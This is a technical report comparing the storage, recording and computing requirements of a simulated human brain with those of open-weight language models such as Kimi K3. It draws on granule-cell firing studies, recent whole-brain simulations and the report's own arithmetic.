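Direct recordings show that granule cells fire much more when an animal is moving than when it is still. *Synaptic representation of locomotion in single cerebellar granule cells* (Powell, Mathy and colleagues, 2015) reports recordings from awake mice on a treadmill. While the mice sat quietly, the cells averaged 0.12 spikes a second, and 62 per cent of them didn't fire at all. In seven cells that the researchers also recorded as the mice walked, the average rose from 0.09 to 5.3 spikes a second. The spikes came in bursts of about a dozen, roughly 11 milliseconds apart. *High Frequency Burst Firing of Granule Cells Ensures Transmission* found a similar pattern in awake rabbits. Their granule cells were mostly silent at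 rest but fired bursts at up to 700 spikes a second when the experimenters rotated the animal.

Granule cell firing rates in other studies vary with the part of the cerebellum and the state of the animal. *In Vivo Differences in Inputs and Spiking Between Neurons in Lobules VI/VII* reports that all 23 granule cells recorded in anaesthetised mice were silent when recording began. *Model cerebellar granule cells can faithfully transmit modulated firing rate signals* cites other studies that found averages of 3 to 6 spikes a second in some areas and no background firing in another.

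If every neuron outside the cortex fired like the granule cells that Powell and colleagues recorded in mice, the whole brain would average 0.13 spikes per neuron per second at rest, with the cortex at Lennie's 0.16. At the granule cells' walking rate, with the cortex at 0.94, the average would be 4.5 (own arithmetic). The upper figure is unlikely to hold for long, because it requires the entire cerebellum to be as active as the small part they recorded during walking. One spike per second is therefore a convenient middle value, with a plausible range from about 0.1 to a few.

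### Four recordings of the same second

The simplest spike record is a list in which each entry identifies the neuron (37 bits) and the millisecond within the current second (10 bits, because 2^10 is 1,024). At one spike per neuron per second, 86 billion neurons produce about 0.5 terabytes of these 47-bit entries each second (own arithmetic). A day's list takes 44 petabytes, roughly 110 times what the European weather centre generates in a day, and a year's list takes 16 exabytes.

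Most of each entry names the neuron, and a better format doesn't need to. Software can go through the neurons in a fixed order and record only where the spikes fall. To find the smallest possible size, divide each neuron's second into 1,000 bins of one millisecond. At one spike a second, the probability p that a given bin contains a spike is 0.001. If spikes are independent, the average number of bits needed for each bin can't be lower than its entropy:

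H = −p log2(p) − (1 − p) log2(1 − p) = 0.00997 + 0.00144 = 0.0114 bits

The first term is the contribution of bins with a spike, which carry about 10 bits each but make up only one in a thousand bins. The second is the contribution of silent bins, which each carry almost nothing. A thousand bins total 11.4 bits per neuron, so 86 billion neurons would produce about 0.12 terabytes a second (own arithmetic). Storing the gaps between spikes with a suitable code gets close to this limit.

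Real spike trains would compress somewhat further because neurons do not fire independently and their rates differ widely. In the least biased mouse recordings, the slower half of the neurons produced only 4.1 per cent of the spikes. Giving a compression program a list of the neurons in the slower half would reduce the 11.4 bits to about 10.7 (own arithmetic). Regular bursts like those of the granule cells would allow further compression.

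A record of voltages is much larger. Sampling one two-byte voltage per neuron 1,000 times a second produces about 170 terabytes a second (own arithmetic). This record is still crude because a spike lasts only about a millisecond and its peak may fall between two samples. It also omits the dendrites, where much of a neuron's processing happens.

A complete record at the electrophysiological level would include all 10^16 state variables in Sandberg and Bostrom's storage estimate. Recording one byte per variable at 10,000 time steps a second would produce 10^20 bytes, or 100 exabytes, every second (own arithmetic). At that rate, the record would fill the world's estimated digital storage in less than three minutes.

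| Recording | Each simulated second | Each simulated day | Each simulated year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spike list, 47 bits per spike | 0.5 terabytes | 44 petabytes | 16 exabytes |
| Compressed spikes, if independent | 0.12 terabytes | 11 petabytes | 3.9 exabytes |
| One voltage per neuron, 1,000 times a second | 170 terabytes | 15 exabytes | 5.4 zettabytes |
| All electrophysiological variables, 10,000 times a second | 100 exabytes | 8,600 zettabytes | 3.2 million zettabytes |

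All the figures in the table are this report's own calculations, and the first two rows are based on an assumed rate of one spike per neuron per second. The largest record is about 200 million times the size of the spike list, although both describe the same second of activity.

### How firing rate and running speed change the totals

The spike list grows in direct proportion to the firing rate. The compressed version grows more slowly, because frequent spikes are less surprising and each takes fewer bits to record (own arithmetic):

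| Average spikes per neuron per second | Spike list, terabytes a second | Compressed, terabytes a second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| 4.5 | 2.3 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.87 |

A plain grid with one bit for every neuron and millisecond takes 10.8 terabytes a second at any firing rate. Above about 21 spikes a second per neuron, a list of spikes is larger than the grid, even if the grid isn't compressed (own arithmetic). The size of the two records of state variables depends on the sampling rate, not the firing rate, because they contain a value for every sample whether or not anything happened.

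Running speed changes how fast an emulation produces data, but not how much it produces per simulated day. An emulation running at a hundredth of real speed writes its spike list at 5 gigabytes per wall-clock second. One running at 100 times real speed writes 50 terabytes per second and fills 16 exabytes, a simulated year's list, in under four days (own arithmetic). At 20 dollars per terabyte per month, storing that list would cost about 3.8 billion dollars a year, or 0.9 billion if compressed (own arithmetic). Other ways of preserving the same information cost far less.

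### Replaying a run in place of storing it

If the software follows its update rules exactly, the operators can delete the activity trace and recompute any part of it from a snapshot and a record of the inputs.

Randomness doesn't prevent this if software generates it. Synapses are unreliable, and Lennie assumes that a spike fails to release any transmitter at half of the synapses it reaches. Suppose an emulation reproduces this by drawing a random bit each time a spike reaches a synapse. If 170 trillion synapses each receive one spike a second, those bits would fill 21 terabytes a second, some 40 times as much as the spike list (own arithmetic). But programs normally generate random numbers with a formula that starts from a value called a seed. The same seed always gives the same sequence, so the bits can be reproduced from a stored seed of a few bytes.

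The inputs do have to be stored, unless they come from a virtual world that the operators can also replay. Their size depends on how many nerve fibres carry signals into the brain. Each optic nerve has about a million, and a guess of 3 million for all the other senses brings the total to 5 million. If each fibre carries 10 spikes a second, and each spike takes 23 bits to identify the fibre and 10 to record the millisecond, the input stream is about 0.2 gigabytes a second (own arithmetic). That is roughly 2,400 times smaller than the spike list. It adds up to 18 terabytes a day, or 6.5 petabytes a year, which is about as much as three snapshots. Hormones and other chemical signals from the body would add little because they change slowly. Even with ten times as many fibres, the input stream would be more than 200 times smaller than the spike list.

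Storage could shrink further if the emulation included its own eyes and ears. The operators would then save only the incoming video and sound, which ordinary compression reduces to a few megabytes a second.

Replaying part of an emulation requires computing it again. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a spiking neuron model of the brain takes 10^18 FLOP for each simulated second, as Coefficient Giving reports it, though Carlsmith suspects that their method should have given ten times as much. At the published figure, replaying one simulated hour takes 3.6 × 10^21 FLOP. Sandberg and Bostrom put the electrophysiological level at 10,000 times more, or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP for the same hour (own arithmetic). Carlsmith's range for the brain's main signalling and learning is much lower, at 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP a second, but he was asking what would be enough to perform the brain's tasks, and an emulation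 also has to reproduce the brain's internal steps.

Replay has to begin at a snapshot, so operators would save new ones periodically. With one snapshot a day, reaching a random moment requires recomputing 12 simulated hours on average. Hourly snapshots cut this to half an hour, but at 2 petabytes each they take up 48 petabytes a day, slightly more than the spike list (own arithmetic). Saving only the changes would take less space, since most of the wiring stays the same from one hour to the next.

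Keeping the spike list along with occasional snapshots means some replays need much less computation. A model neuron's input is mostly the times at which spikes reach it, and the list contains these for every neuron. A researcher who wants the voltages inside one neuron's dendrites can therefore rerun that neuron alone. At the electrophysiological level, this takes around 10^11 FLOP per simulated second, compared with 10^22 for the whole brain (own arithmetic). The list would have to give the exact time step of each spike, which raises its data rate from 0.5 to 0.55 terabytes a second at 10,000 time steps per second (own arithmetic).

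Some signals don't travel as spikes. Carlsmith's review describes gap junctions, which pass current directly between cells, and chemical messengers that diffuse through the surrounding tissue. If the emulation included these signals, the operators would have to record them too, or rerun the neighbouring cells at the same time.

### What breaks an exact replay

A computer that repeats the same operations in the same order gets the same result, but a human-scale emulation would run on thousands of processors, where the order can change from one run to the next. Order affects the result because computers round after each addition. For example, a machine that keeps three digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. A neuron's voltage is the sum of thousands of inputs from many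 processors. If the software adds them in the order they arrive, a small network delay can change the last digit of the voltage.

That difference can grow quickly if the emulation is chaotic. If it doubled every 10 milliseconds, an error in the sixteenth digit would reach the first digit in about half a second (own arithmetic from an assumed doubling time). Some neuron would then fire in one run but not in the other, and the detailed spike patterns of the two runs would soon have little in common. The replay could still pass Sandberg and Bostrom's softer test of behaving as the original brain might have. That is enough to study typical behaviour, such as how often a region becomes active during speech. But if someone wants to know why the emulation gave a particular answer, a replay that diverges before that point shows a different train of thought from the one that led to the answer.

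Other changes have the same effect. A different kind of chip may round numbers differently, and a new version of a mathematical library may use another method to calculate exponentials. If processors share one stream of random numbers, a delay on one of them can give a neuron the number that its neighbour would otherwise have received. The hardware also occasionally makes an undetected error.

Programmers can prevent most of these problems. They can make the software add inputs in a fixed order, or store voltages as whole numbers, which give the same sum in any order as long as the total stays within range. They can calculate each random number from the seed, the synapse's identifier and the time step, so that the order in which processors request the numbers doesn't matter. These measures may slow the emulation down, and the operators also have to preserve the original software and compatible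 hardware. To check a replay, they can save a checksum of all the spikes in each simulated second. At 32 bytes each, the checksums for a simulated year take about one gigabyte (own arithmetic), and the first mismatch shows when the replay went wrong.

### Analysing the emulation while it runs

Another way to avoid storing the trace is to analyse it immediately and keep only the results. This also avoids moving the raw data across the machine. Zanichelli and colleagues find that memory capacity and the connections between processors, not raw processing power, are now the main hardware limits on mammal-scale simulations. Calculating an average on the processor that already holds the values puts much less load on those connections than copying every value to disk.

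How much space a summary saves depends on what it records. If the software divides the brain into 100,000 regions and saves each region's average voltage 1,000 times a second, the output is 0.2 gigabytes a second. Saving a one-byte spike count for every neuron once a second produces 86 gigabytes a second, still a sixth of the full spike list. Some summaries are larger than the data they summarize. There are about 3.7 × 10^21 possible pairs of neurons, so a table with one byte for the correlation between each pair would fill 3.7 zettabytes. Including only pairs connected by a synapse would reduce the table to at most 170 terabytes (all own arithmetic).

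Software could also hold the last ten seconds of every neuron's voltage in memory, which takes 1.7 petabytes (own arithmetic), and write that data to disk only when a chosen event occurs, such as the start of a seizure. CERN's filters select particle collisions on a similar principle.

The drawback is that researchers have to choose their question beforehand. Levenstein and Okun describe neurons in the auditory cortex that responded to a sound by changing the intervals between their spikes but not their firing rates. Anyone who had saved only firing rates would have concluded that those neurons did not respond to the sound, and could not have corrected the mistake from the saved data. Powell and colleagues found that a single granule cell's activity could sometimes predict the timing of a mouse's steps. An average over a whole region could easily hide such a signal, because different cells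 fire at different points in the step.

An exact replay lets researchers measure something they didn't record the first time, but each new measurement may require rerunning the whole emulation. It makes sense to collect many summaries on each run, since calculating an extra average takes little computation compared with updating the emulated brain. The measuring programs must not alter the emulation, but even one that only reads values can delay messages between processors. If the software adds inputs in the order they arrive, that delay can make the replay diverge from the original run.

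## What human-scale brain simulations have needed and recorded

Two research groups have simulated networks with as many neurons as a human brain, and a third has simulated a mouse's cerebral cortex in far more detail. These runs show that current supercomputers can hold and update human-scale networks, but not that anyone has emulated a brain. In both human-scale models, software assigned the individual connections at random, and they never changed during the run.

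Simulations with tens of billions of neurons date back to at least 2012, when IBM's team presented a program called Compass. It simulated 65 billion neurons and 16 trillion synapses at 388 times slower than real time, according to a survey by Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2023) in *Digital Twin Brain*. The newer runs have more synapses and take their large-scale layout from scans of human brains.

### The Fudan University model

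The run that Schons calls "basic" comes from the same group, at Fudan University in Shanghai. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) describes a network of 86 billion leaky integrate-and-fire neurons on 14,012 graphics processors (GPUs). *Nature Computational Science* published the work in 2024.

They began with MRI scans of one person, Jianfeng Feng, the paper's corresponding author. They divided his grey matter into 23,863 3-millimetre cubes and assigned neurons to each cube in proportion to its grey matter. They used a second kind of scan, which tracks water moving along bundles of axons, to estimate the probability of a connection between any two cubes. Software picked each neuron's partners at random according to those probabilities and set each connection's strength at random between 0 and 1. Inside the cortical cubes, it followed a layered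 circuit that other researchers had measured in cats.

About 4 million pairs of cubes were connected, or 0.72 per cent of the possible pairs. At four bytes per pair, the part of the wiring that came from Feng's own brain would fit in about 16 megabytes (own arithmetic), compared with roughly 2 petabytes for a snapshot of a person's actual synapses.

The published 47.8 trillion synapses are probably also double-counted. Each neuron in the cortex received 1,000 connections on average, and each neuron in the cerebellum received 100. The whole model therefore had about 23.9 trillion connections, half the published figure (own arithmetic). Each connection acted through two types of receptor, and Lu and colleagues seem to have counted it once for each type. If so, the model had about a seventh of the 170 trillion synapses that a human brain may have.

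One simulated second took 65 seconds to compute when neurons fired an average of 7 spikes per second, 78.8 seconds at 15 spikes per second and 118.8 seconds at 30. All three firing rates are well above the plausible range for a human brain. The timed runs covered four simulated seconds, so the fastest took a little over four minutes (own arithmetic). According to the 2023 paper, which reports the same speeds, they exclude input and output, so they don't include the time needed to save data.

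Lu and colleagues could record spikes, voltages and synaptic currents, but they do not give the total volume they saved. Most of their published analysis uses a much smaller summary, the blood-oxygen signal that a functional MRI (fMRI) scanner would detect, which the software calculated from the number of spikes in each cube. The paper also plots individual spikes for two of the cubes. Storing the fMRI signal as one four-byte value per cube every 0.8 seconds takes about 0.12 megabytes per simulated second. A list of every spike at the lowest firing rate would take 3.5 terabytes per simulated second, about 30 million times as much (own arithmetic). The list for all four seconds would be 14 terabytes, a modest amount for a supercomputer's disks.

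While Feng rested, the simulated fMRI signal matched his real one with an average correlation of 0.93. This match is less impressive because the fitting procedure had adjusted the model's synaptic strengths to follow that same signal. A second experiment, in which Feng looked at pictures and rated how pleasant they were in 30 trials, was a better test. The researchers fitted the input to the model's primary visual area to his recorded signal and left the other areas at their resting settings. The average correlation across the brain fell to 0.53. A formula trained on Feng's brain activity then predicted his ratings from the model's activity, with a correlation of 0.575. Some of the information behind that prediction may have come directly from his brain, since the model's visual input was fitted to his recorded signal.

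Neither result is strong evidence about individual neurons. Lu and colleagues first fitted a smaller model with 200 million neurons and 100 connections per neuron, and they report that larger networks with the same fitted settings gave very similar fMRI signals. If a model with 0.2 per cent of the neurons produces a very similar signal, matching the signal can't confirm that the rest are simulated correctly.

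They also checked the program's numerical accuracy by embedding a small test network in the full model and running the same network separately on ordinary processors. Over one second, the spike times agreed to the millisecond and the voltages to within one part in 10,000. However, reducing the time step from 1 to 0.001 milliseconds changed the voltages by about 5 per cent, and the errors tended to grow in longer runs.

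### CerebroSim

*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), from Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou, reports the largest run so far, a network of 86 billion point neurons and 100 trillion synapses on the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen. The group also used MRI data to set the number of neurons in each region and the probability of connections between regions. Unlike the Fudan model, theirs includes the delay before each spike arrives. Neither model includes learning. Feng and colleagues left it out because they judged the biological evidence too weak to set its parameters across a whole brain.

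The run used 18,432 of LineShine's 22,680 nodes (a node is one computer in the cluster) and sustained 24.44 petaflop/s, or about 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP per second. The whole-brain model needed the memory of at least 4,608 nodes. Each node has 64 gigabytes of fast memory and 512 gigabytes of slower memory, so 4,608 nodes have about 2.65 petabytes in total (own arithmetic).

The calculation took about 2,900 seconds, but Feng and colleagues do not report how much simulated time that covered, so readers cannot calculate its speed relative to a real brain. The simulated time cannot be inferred from the total of about 7 × 10^19 FLOP (own arithmetic) either, because the work in each simulated second depends on the firing rate, which Feng and colleagues also do not report.

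Feng and colleagues publish much less of the activity than Lu and colleagues do. Two plots, one of a normal condition and one of a simulated epileptic condition, show the spikes of 5,638 neurons from the part of the cortex that processes touch, or about one neuron in 15 million (own arithmetic). Feng and colleagues write that in the epileptic condition, excitatory neurons fire in more irregular clusters and inhibitory neurons follow them less closely. They don't compare the two conditions statistically, compare the results with recordings from patients, or report how much data was written to disk.

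### Regenerating synapses from a seed

CerebroSim can run without storing its synapses because the model draws its connections from a random number generator and the software can recreate them from a seed. Knight and Nowotny had already used the same idea on GPUs for a much smaller network.

1. Before the run, the software stores a short description of each projection, a group of connections from one population of neurons to another.
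2. When a neuron fires, its identity number travels to every process that contains some of its targets. (A process is one of 16 copies of the program on each node, each responsible for its own share of the neurons.)
3. The receiving process looks up the neuron in an index and finds the relevant projections.
4. It calculates a seed from the neuron's number, the projection, its own number, the time of the spike, the current time and a few other values.
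5. The generator expands the seed into a series of random numbers, which determine the target, strength and delay of each synapse due to act at that moment.
6. The process adds the strengths to the targets' inputs and discards the synapses.

The next time the neuron fires, the same steps recreate the same synapses. The seed presumably depends only on the difference between the two times in step 4, since otherwise every spike would produce new connections.

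The index in step 3 also had to be compressed. A conventional format keeps an entry on every process for every neuron in the brain, including the many neurons with no targets there. At four bytes per entry, each process would need 344 gigabytes (own arithmetic), but a node has only 576 gigabytes for its 16 processes. CerebroSim keeps entries only for neurons that have targets on the process. Feng and colleagues tested index compression and synapse regeneration on 144 nodes with 0.78 per cent of the brain's regions. Compressing the index alone cut memory use to 65.0 per cent of the baseline, and regenerating the synapses as well cut it to 21.8 per cent.

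They do not say whether the headline run regenerated its synapses. It may have stored them, given how much memory it needed. A target, a strength and a delay fit in about 12 bytes, so 100 trillion stored synapses would take 1.2 petabytes (own arithmetic), which would help to explain why the model needed so many nodes. But this is weak evidence, because the index could also be large at full scale.

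Regenerating a network from a seed can't reproduce a particular person's brain. A 64-bit seed can select one of about 2 × 10^19 networks. If a person's wiring contains 5 bits of information per synapse, 170 trillion synapses could be wired in about 2^(8.5 × 10^14) different ways (own arithmetic), so the chance that any seed gives the right wiring is practically zero. Storing a list of corrections wouldn't help, because almost every synapse would need correcting. A seed that could specify the person's wiring would have to be as long as the compressed wiring diagram, so it would save no storage.

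Regenerating synapses at each spike also erases learning, because a synapse that has grown stronger is recreated at its original strength. The software could store the changed synapses and regenerate the rest, but the saving would shrink as the brain learned. The 21.8 per cent therefore applies to models with random, fixed connections, and estimates of the memory needed to emulate a person should be based on stored synapses.

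### A detailed mouse cortex

The third run had far fewer neurons but represented each one in more detail. The University of Electro-Communications (2025), the Allen Institute and other partners simulated a whole mouse cortex, with 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. According to the *Publication* page of Neulite, the simulation program, they used "perisomatic" neurons, a type of model that places the active ion channels around the cell body and treats the dendrites as passive cables. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute told GeekWire that each neuron had hundreds of compartments. One second of simulated activity took at most 32 seconds to compute.

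Models of this type had reached a similar neuron count before, but the Fugaku run was much faster. Lu and colleagues list a 2005 simulation by Djurfeldt and colleagues that had 22 million neurons with several compartments each and ran nearly 6,000 times slower than real time.

It also provides a check on theoretical estimates of computing needs. Feng and colleagues cite an estimated speed of 7.31 petaflop/s for the run, which used 145,728 nodes. If that speed and the 32 seconds describe the same run, each neuron took about 2.6 × 10^10 FLOP per simulated second. At that rate, 86 billion neurons would take 2.2 × 10^21 FLOP per simulated second, about a fifth of Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate for the electrophysiological level. At CerebroSim's sustained speed, one simulated second would then take about 25 hours (own arithmetic). Human neurons have larger dendritic trees than mouse neurons,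 so they would probably need more computation than this.

The team has released an animation of the cortex at rest in which neurons flash when they fire. For clarity, it shows only 1 per cent of the neurons, about 90,000, according to the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations*. In GEN's *Brain simulation*, Arkhipov calls the run "a technical milestone". In May 2026 the Allen Institute still estimated that emulating a human brain was a few decades away.

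### Why memory and data movement set the limits

Measurements from these runs confirm the two hardware limits that Zanichelli and colleagues name: memory and the links between processors. A simulation that stores its synapses can have only as many as fit in memory. The table compares several runs on this basis. The first three come from the surveys by Lu and colleagues: a 2009 IBM model based on a cat's brain, and two networks run on Japan's K computer, one by Kunkel and colleagues and the other by Igarashi and colleagues.

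| Run | Synapses | Memory available | Bytes per synapse, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, 2009 | 8.9 trillion | 144 terabytes | 16 |
| Kunkel and colleagues, 2014 | 11.1 trillion | 1.3 petabytes | 120 |
| Igarashi and colleagues, 2019 | 24.5 trillion | 1.0 petabyte | 41 |
| Lu and colleagues | 23.9 trillion | 224 terabytes on GPUs, 672 in total | 9 on GPUs, 28 in total |
| CerebroSim, smallest whole-brain run | 100 trillion | 2.65 petabytes | 27 |

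The last column is this report's own arithmetic, as are all the memory figures except IBM's 144 terabytes and Lu and colleagues' 224. All runs except Kunkel and colleagues' had 9 to 41 bytes available per synapse, close to the 12 to 28 bytes estimated earlier for a synapse in a snapshot. From 2009 to 2026, the number of synapses grew about elevenfold and the memory about eighteenfold. Lu and colleagues found that a model with ten times as many synapses per neuron needs about nine times as much hardware. At that rate, giving their model 170 trillion connections would take roughly 90,000 of their 16-gigabyte GPUs (own arithmetic).

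Processors in these runs spend most of their time waiting for data, so faster arithmetic units alone would help very little. When a spike arrives, the program has to fetch a record of perhaps 12 bytes for each synapse. It then does only one or two operations with the record, adding the synapse's strength to the target neuron's input, possibly after scaling it. A LineShine node can do about 15 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from its fast memory, so it would need around 180 operations per synapse to stay busy (own arithmetic). The target neurons are also scattered across memory, which slows access further. CerebroSim achieved only 1.1 per cent of the peak speed of its nodes, and the Fugaku run achieved less than 2 per cent of that machine's peak (own arithmetic).

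The network between nodes has a similar problem. CerebroSim's spike messages average 357 bytes, but a network link reaches its full speed only with packets of 4,000 to 8,000 bytes. One process may also have to send messages to tens of thousands of others. Feng and colleagues bundle messages that are going in the same direction and pass them along in several hops. They also use the biological delay between a spike and its effect. If a spike affects its target 5 milliseconds later in simulated time, the program can send it while the processors work on something else. These measures improved the program's overall performance by 59 to 262 per cent compared with standard communication routines.

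Adding nodes helps only while there is enough calculation to hide the communication time. When Feng and colleagues ran half of the brain on 9,216 nodes, the simulation scaled at 93 per cent efficiency. On 18,432 nodes the efficiency fell to 71 per cent, because each node had less to calculate but still had to exchange messages over the network. In the Fudan model, every GPU must finish its step before any can begin the next, so the slowest GPU determines the speed. This may be why raising the firing rate from 7 to 30 spikes a second less than doubled the computing time. A straight line through the published timings suggests that the model would still need about 50 seconds per simulated second at one spike per neuron per second (own arithmetic).

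Recording shares network links with the simulation. In the Fudan model, nodes send firing rates and any other values researchers want to a single main node, and Lu and colleagues note that congestion there can slow the transfer. A node's network link carries at most 25 gigabytes a second. At 7 spikes per neuron per second, the full spike list for one simulated second would take at least 140 seconds to reach the main node, more than twice the 65 seconds needed to simulate it (own arithmetic). If each node instead wrote its own share to disk, it would write less than 16 megabytes a second on average (own arithmetic), which an ordinary hard drive can handle.

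## How frontier language models compare in size and activity

The smallest CerebroSim run of a whole brain needed the memory of 4,608 nodes. By contrast, a compressed version of Mistral Large 4, one of the biggest language models that anyone can download, runs on four GPUs (Stanciuc, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, 2026).

### Parameter counts in 2026

Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters (also called weights), so outsiders can count them. Mistral, a French company, says its Large 4 model has one trillion parameters. Amazon's Ergo is slightly larger, at 1.1 trillion, according to ABC Money's *Amazon launches Ergo, a 1.1 trillion-parameter open AI model* (2026). Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and describes it on its Kimi blog as the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters. *The Capability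 Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on model design revised after that release, also lists K3 as the largest so far. The newer Kimi K3.1 Pro is the same size, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

| Model | Parameters | Active for each token | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7 per cent |
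| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 55 billion | 5.0 per cent |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 52 billion | 5.2 per cent |

The figures in the last column were calculated for this report. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) gives 49 billion active parameters for the preview of Mistral Large 4. Three more weeks of training would not normally change that number, so the two reports may count different parts of the model.

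Only a few per cent of the parameters are active for each token because these models contain many small networks, called experts, and use only some of them at a time. In K3, 92 of the 93 layers have 896 experts each, and a router picks 16 per layer for each token. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, written before Moonshot published the weights, estimated 50 billion active parameters, about half the true figure. The chosen experts across all 92 layers hold about 49 billion parameters (own arithmetic), so the estimate probably left out the parts of the model that every token passes through.

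OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not disclose the parameter counts of their leading models. The Decoder's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's next leap depends on building "much larger base models"* quotes Sundar Pichai on the size the next generation will need, but gives no number. A hypothetical closed model ten times the size of K3 would have 28 trillion parameters, about a sixth of the 170 trillion synapses that a human brain may have (own arithmetic).

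### From parameter counts to bytes

A brain with 170 trillion synapses has 170 times as many synapses as Mistral Large 4 has parameters. The wider range of 100 to 1,000 trillion synapses gives a ratio of 100 to 1,000. If each synapse takes 8 bytes and each parameter takes 2, the brain needs 400 to 4,000 times as much storage as the model (own arithmetic).

K3 has more parameters but stores most of them in less space each. Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*, a copy of Moonshot's description of the model, specifies 4-bit weights. According to the configuration file, as summarised in SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*, the 896 experts use 4-bit weights, but the attention parts and some others do not. The experts have about 2.72 trillion parameters, which take up 1.45 terabytes at 4 bits each plus a shared 8-bit scaling factor for every 32 parameters. Storing the rest at 16 bits brings the total to about 1.6 terabytes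 (own arithmetic), which fits on a single hard drive.

### How much activity one token produces

The simplest estimate of a language model's activity counts the numbers that each layer passes on. The model's "width" is how many numbers each layer passes on per token. K3 has 93 layers and a width of 7,168, so each token produces 93 × 7,168 = 666,624 numbers, or 1.3 megabytes at 2 bytes per number (own arithmetic).

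Each layer also computes many numbers that it doesn't pass on. In the attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, the layer turns each token's list into a query, a key and a value. It compares the query with earlier tokens' keys to determine how much of each token's value to use. K3 does this in 96 parallel units called heads. Each head has a query, a key, a value and an output of 128 numbers each.

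The token then goes through the feed-forward part, which contains the experts. Every token uses the 16 chosen experts and 2 shared ones. If the shared experts are the same size as the others, each of the 18 computes 3,072 intermediate numbers. The one layer without experts computes 33,792 intermediate numbers.

| Activations in Kimi K3 | Calculation | Numbers per token | Megabytes at 2 bytes each |
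|---|---|---|---|
| Lists passed between layers | 93 × 7,168 | 0.67 million | 1.3 |
| Attention | 93 × 96 × 4 × 128 | 4.57 million | 9.1 |
| Feed-forward | 92 × 18 × 3,072 + 33,792 | 5.12 million | 10.2 |
| Total | | 10.4 million | 21 |

The figures in the table are this report's own calculations from the published configuration. The total is about 16 times the simple estimate. Including the gates (numbers that scale other numbers up or down) and the separate output of every expert could make it roughly three times higher. Using one byte per number, as K3 does in part of its arithmetic, would halve the total.

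The table also omits the scores from comparing queries with keys. In 24 of K3's layers, each head computes one score for every earlier token, which adds up to 2,304 scores per earlier token across the model. Once a text is longer than about 4,500 tokens, the scores outnumber everything in the table. At K3's limit of about a million tokens, each new token produces 2.4 billion scores, which would take 4.8 gigabytes to store (own arithmetic). Software normally computes the scores in small blocks and discards them immediately, and it can recompute them from the queries and keys.

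The attention cache holds the activations that the software keeps in memory for later tokens. The 24 layers that attend to individual tokens compress each token's keys and values into 512 numbers per layer, so each token adds about 25 kilobytes to the cache. A full context of a million tokens takes 26 gigabytes. The other 69 layers merge all earlier tokens into fixed-size tables. If each head has a table of 128 by 128 numbers, as is usual in this design, the tables hold 109 million numbers and take another 0.2 gigabytes (all own arithmetic). The cache adds very little to the total activity, since each token's entry is about a thousandth of the 21 megabytes.

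*Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* gives K3's generation speed as 62 tokens a second, which works out to 1.3 gigabytes of activations a second (own arithmetic). According to ABC Money, Ergo generates about 400 tokens a second on Amazon's cloud service, or 2,200 in a special mode on a new chip. At those speeds, a model with K3's dimensions would produce 8 or 46 gigabytes a second (own arithmetic).

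Models also read faster than they write, because they can process the tokens of a prompt in parallel. K3 would produce 22 terabytes of activations while reading a million-token prompt, as much data as the brain's spike list for about 43 seconds (own arithmetic).

### The two systems side by side

The table compares an emulated brain running at normal speed with one copy of K3 answering one user at 62 tokens a second. The brain figures come from the earlier estimates of snapshots and activity traces, assuming one spike per neuron per second.

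| Quantity | Emulated brain | Kimi K3 | Brain divided by K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses against parameters | 170 trillion (100 to 1,000 trillion) | 2.8 trillion | 61 (36 to 360) |
| Snapshot against weights | 2.1 petabytes (1.2 to 12.4) | 1.6 terabytes | 1,300 (770 to 7,700) |
| Neuron voltages at one instant against activations for one token | 86 billion | 10.4 million | 8,300 |
| State variables against numbers kept from earlier tokens | 850 trillion, at five per synapse | 13 billion, with a full context | 65,000 |
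| Spike list against activations, per second | 0.5 terabytes | 1.3 gigabytes | 390 |
| All electrophysiological variables against activations, per second | 100 exabytes | 1.3 gigabytes | 78 billion |
| Input needed to replay one second | 0.2 gigabytes | 140 bytes | 1.5 million |

All the ratios are this report's own calculations. The smallest is 61 and the largest is 78 billion, so saying that a brain is "a thousand times bigger" than a language model means little without specifying the quantity compared and the level of detail.

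The spike list makes the two systems look closer than they are, because it contains only the messages between neurons, whereas the K3 figure includes most of what the model computes. A similarly complete brain record would include the voltages inside every neuron, as in the 100-exabyte row. But that row may exaggerate the difference. Nobody knows whether an emulation needs so many variables, and the record would compress well because successive voltages in the same compartment are usually almost equal.

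The gap in the last row is so large because text is a very compact input. K3 has a vocabulary of 163,840 tokens, so 18 bits identify each one, and a full context of a million tokens fits in 2.4 megabytes (own arithmetic). A replay needs only those 2.4 megabytes and the weights. The state of a newly scanned brain can't be recomputed this way, because nobody recorded everything its owner saw and heard from birth.

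The per-second rows also depend on generation speed, and 62 tokens a second is far faster than a person speaks. At four tokens a second, close to ordinary speech, K3 would produce 83 megabytes of activations a second. The spike list would then be about 6,000 times larger than the activations, compared with 390 times at 62 tokens a second (own arithmetic).

### Whether a synapse corresponds to a parameter

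Developers often make this comparison too. In *2.8万亿！全球参数最大的开源模型发布*, a report in China's Science and Technology Daily, 崔 (2026) cites a Moonshot representative who likened parameters to the neural connections in a human brain and said that more parameters raise the limit on a model's ability.

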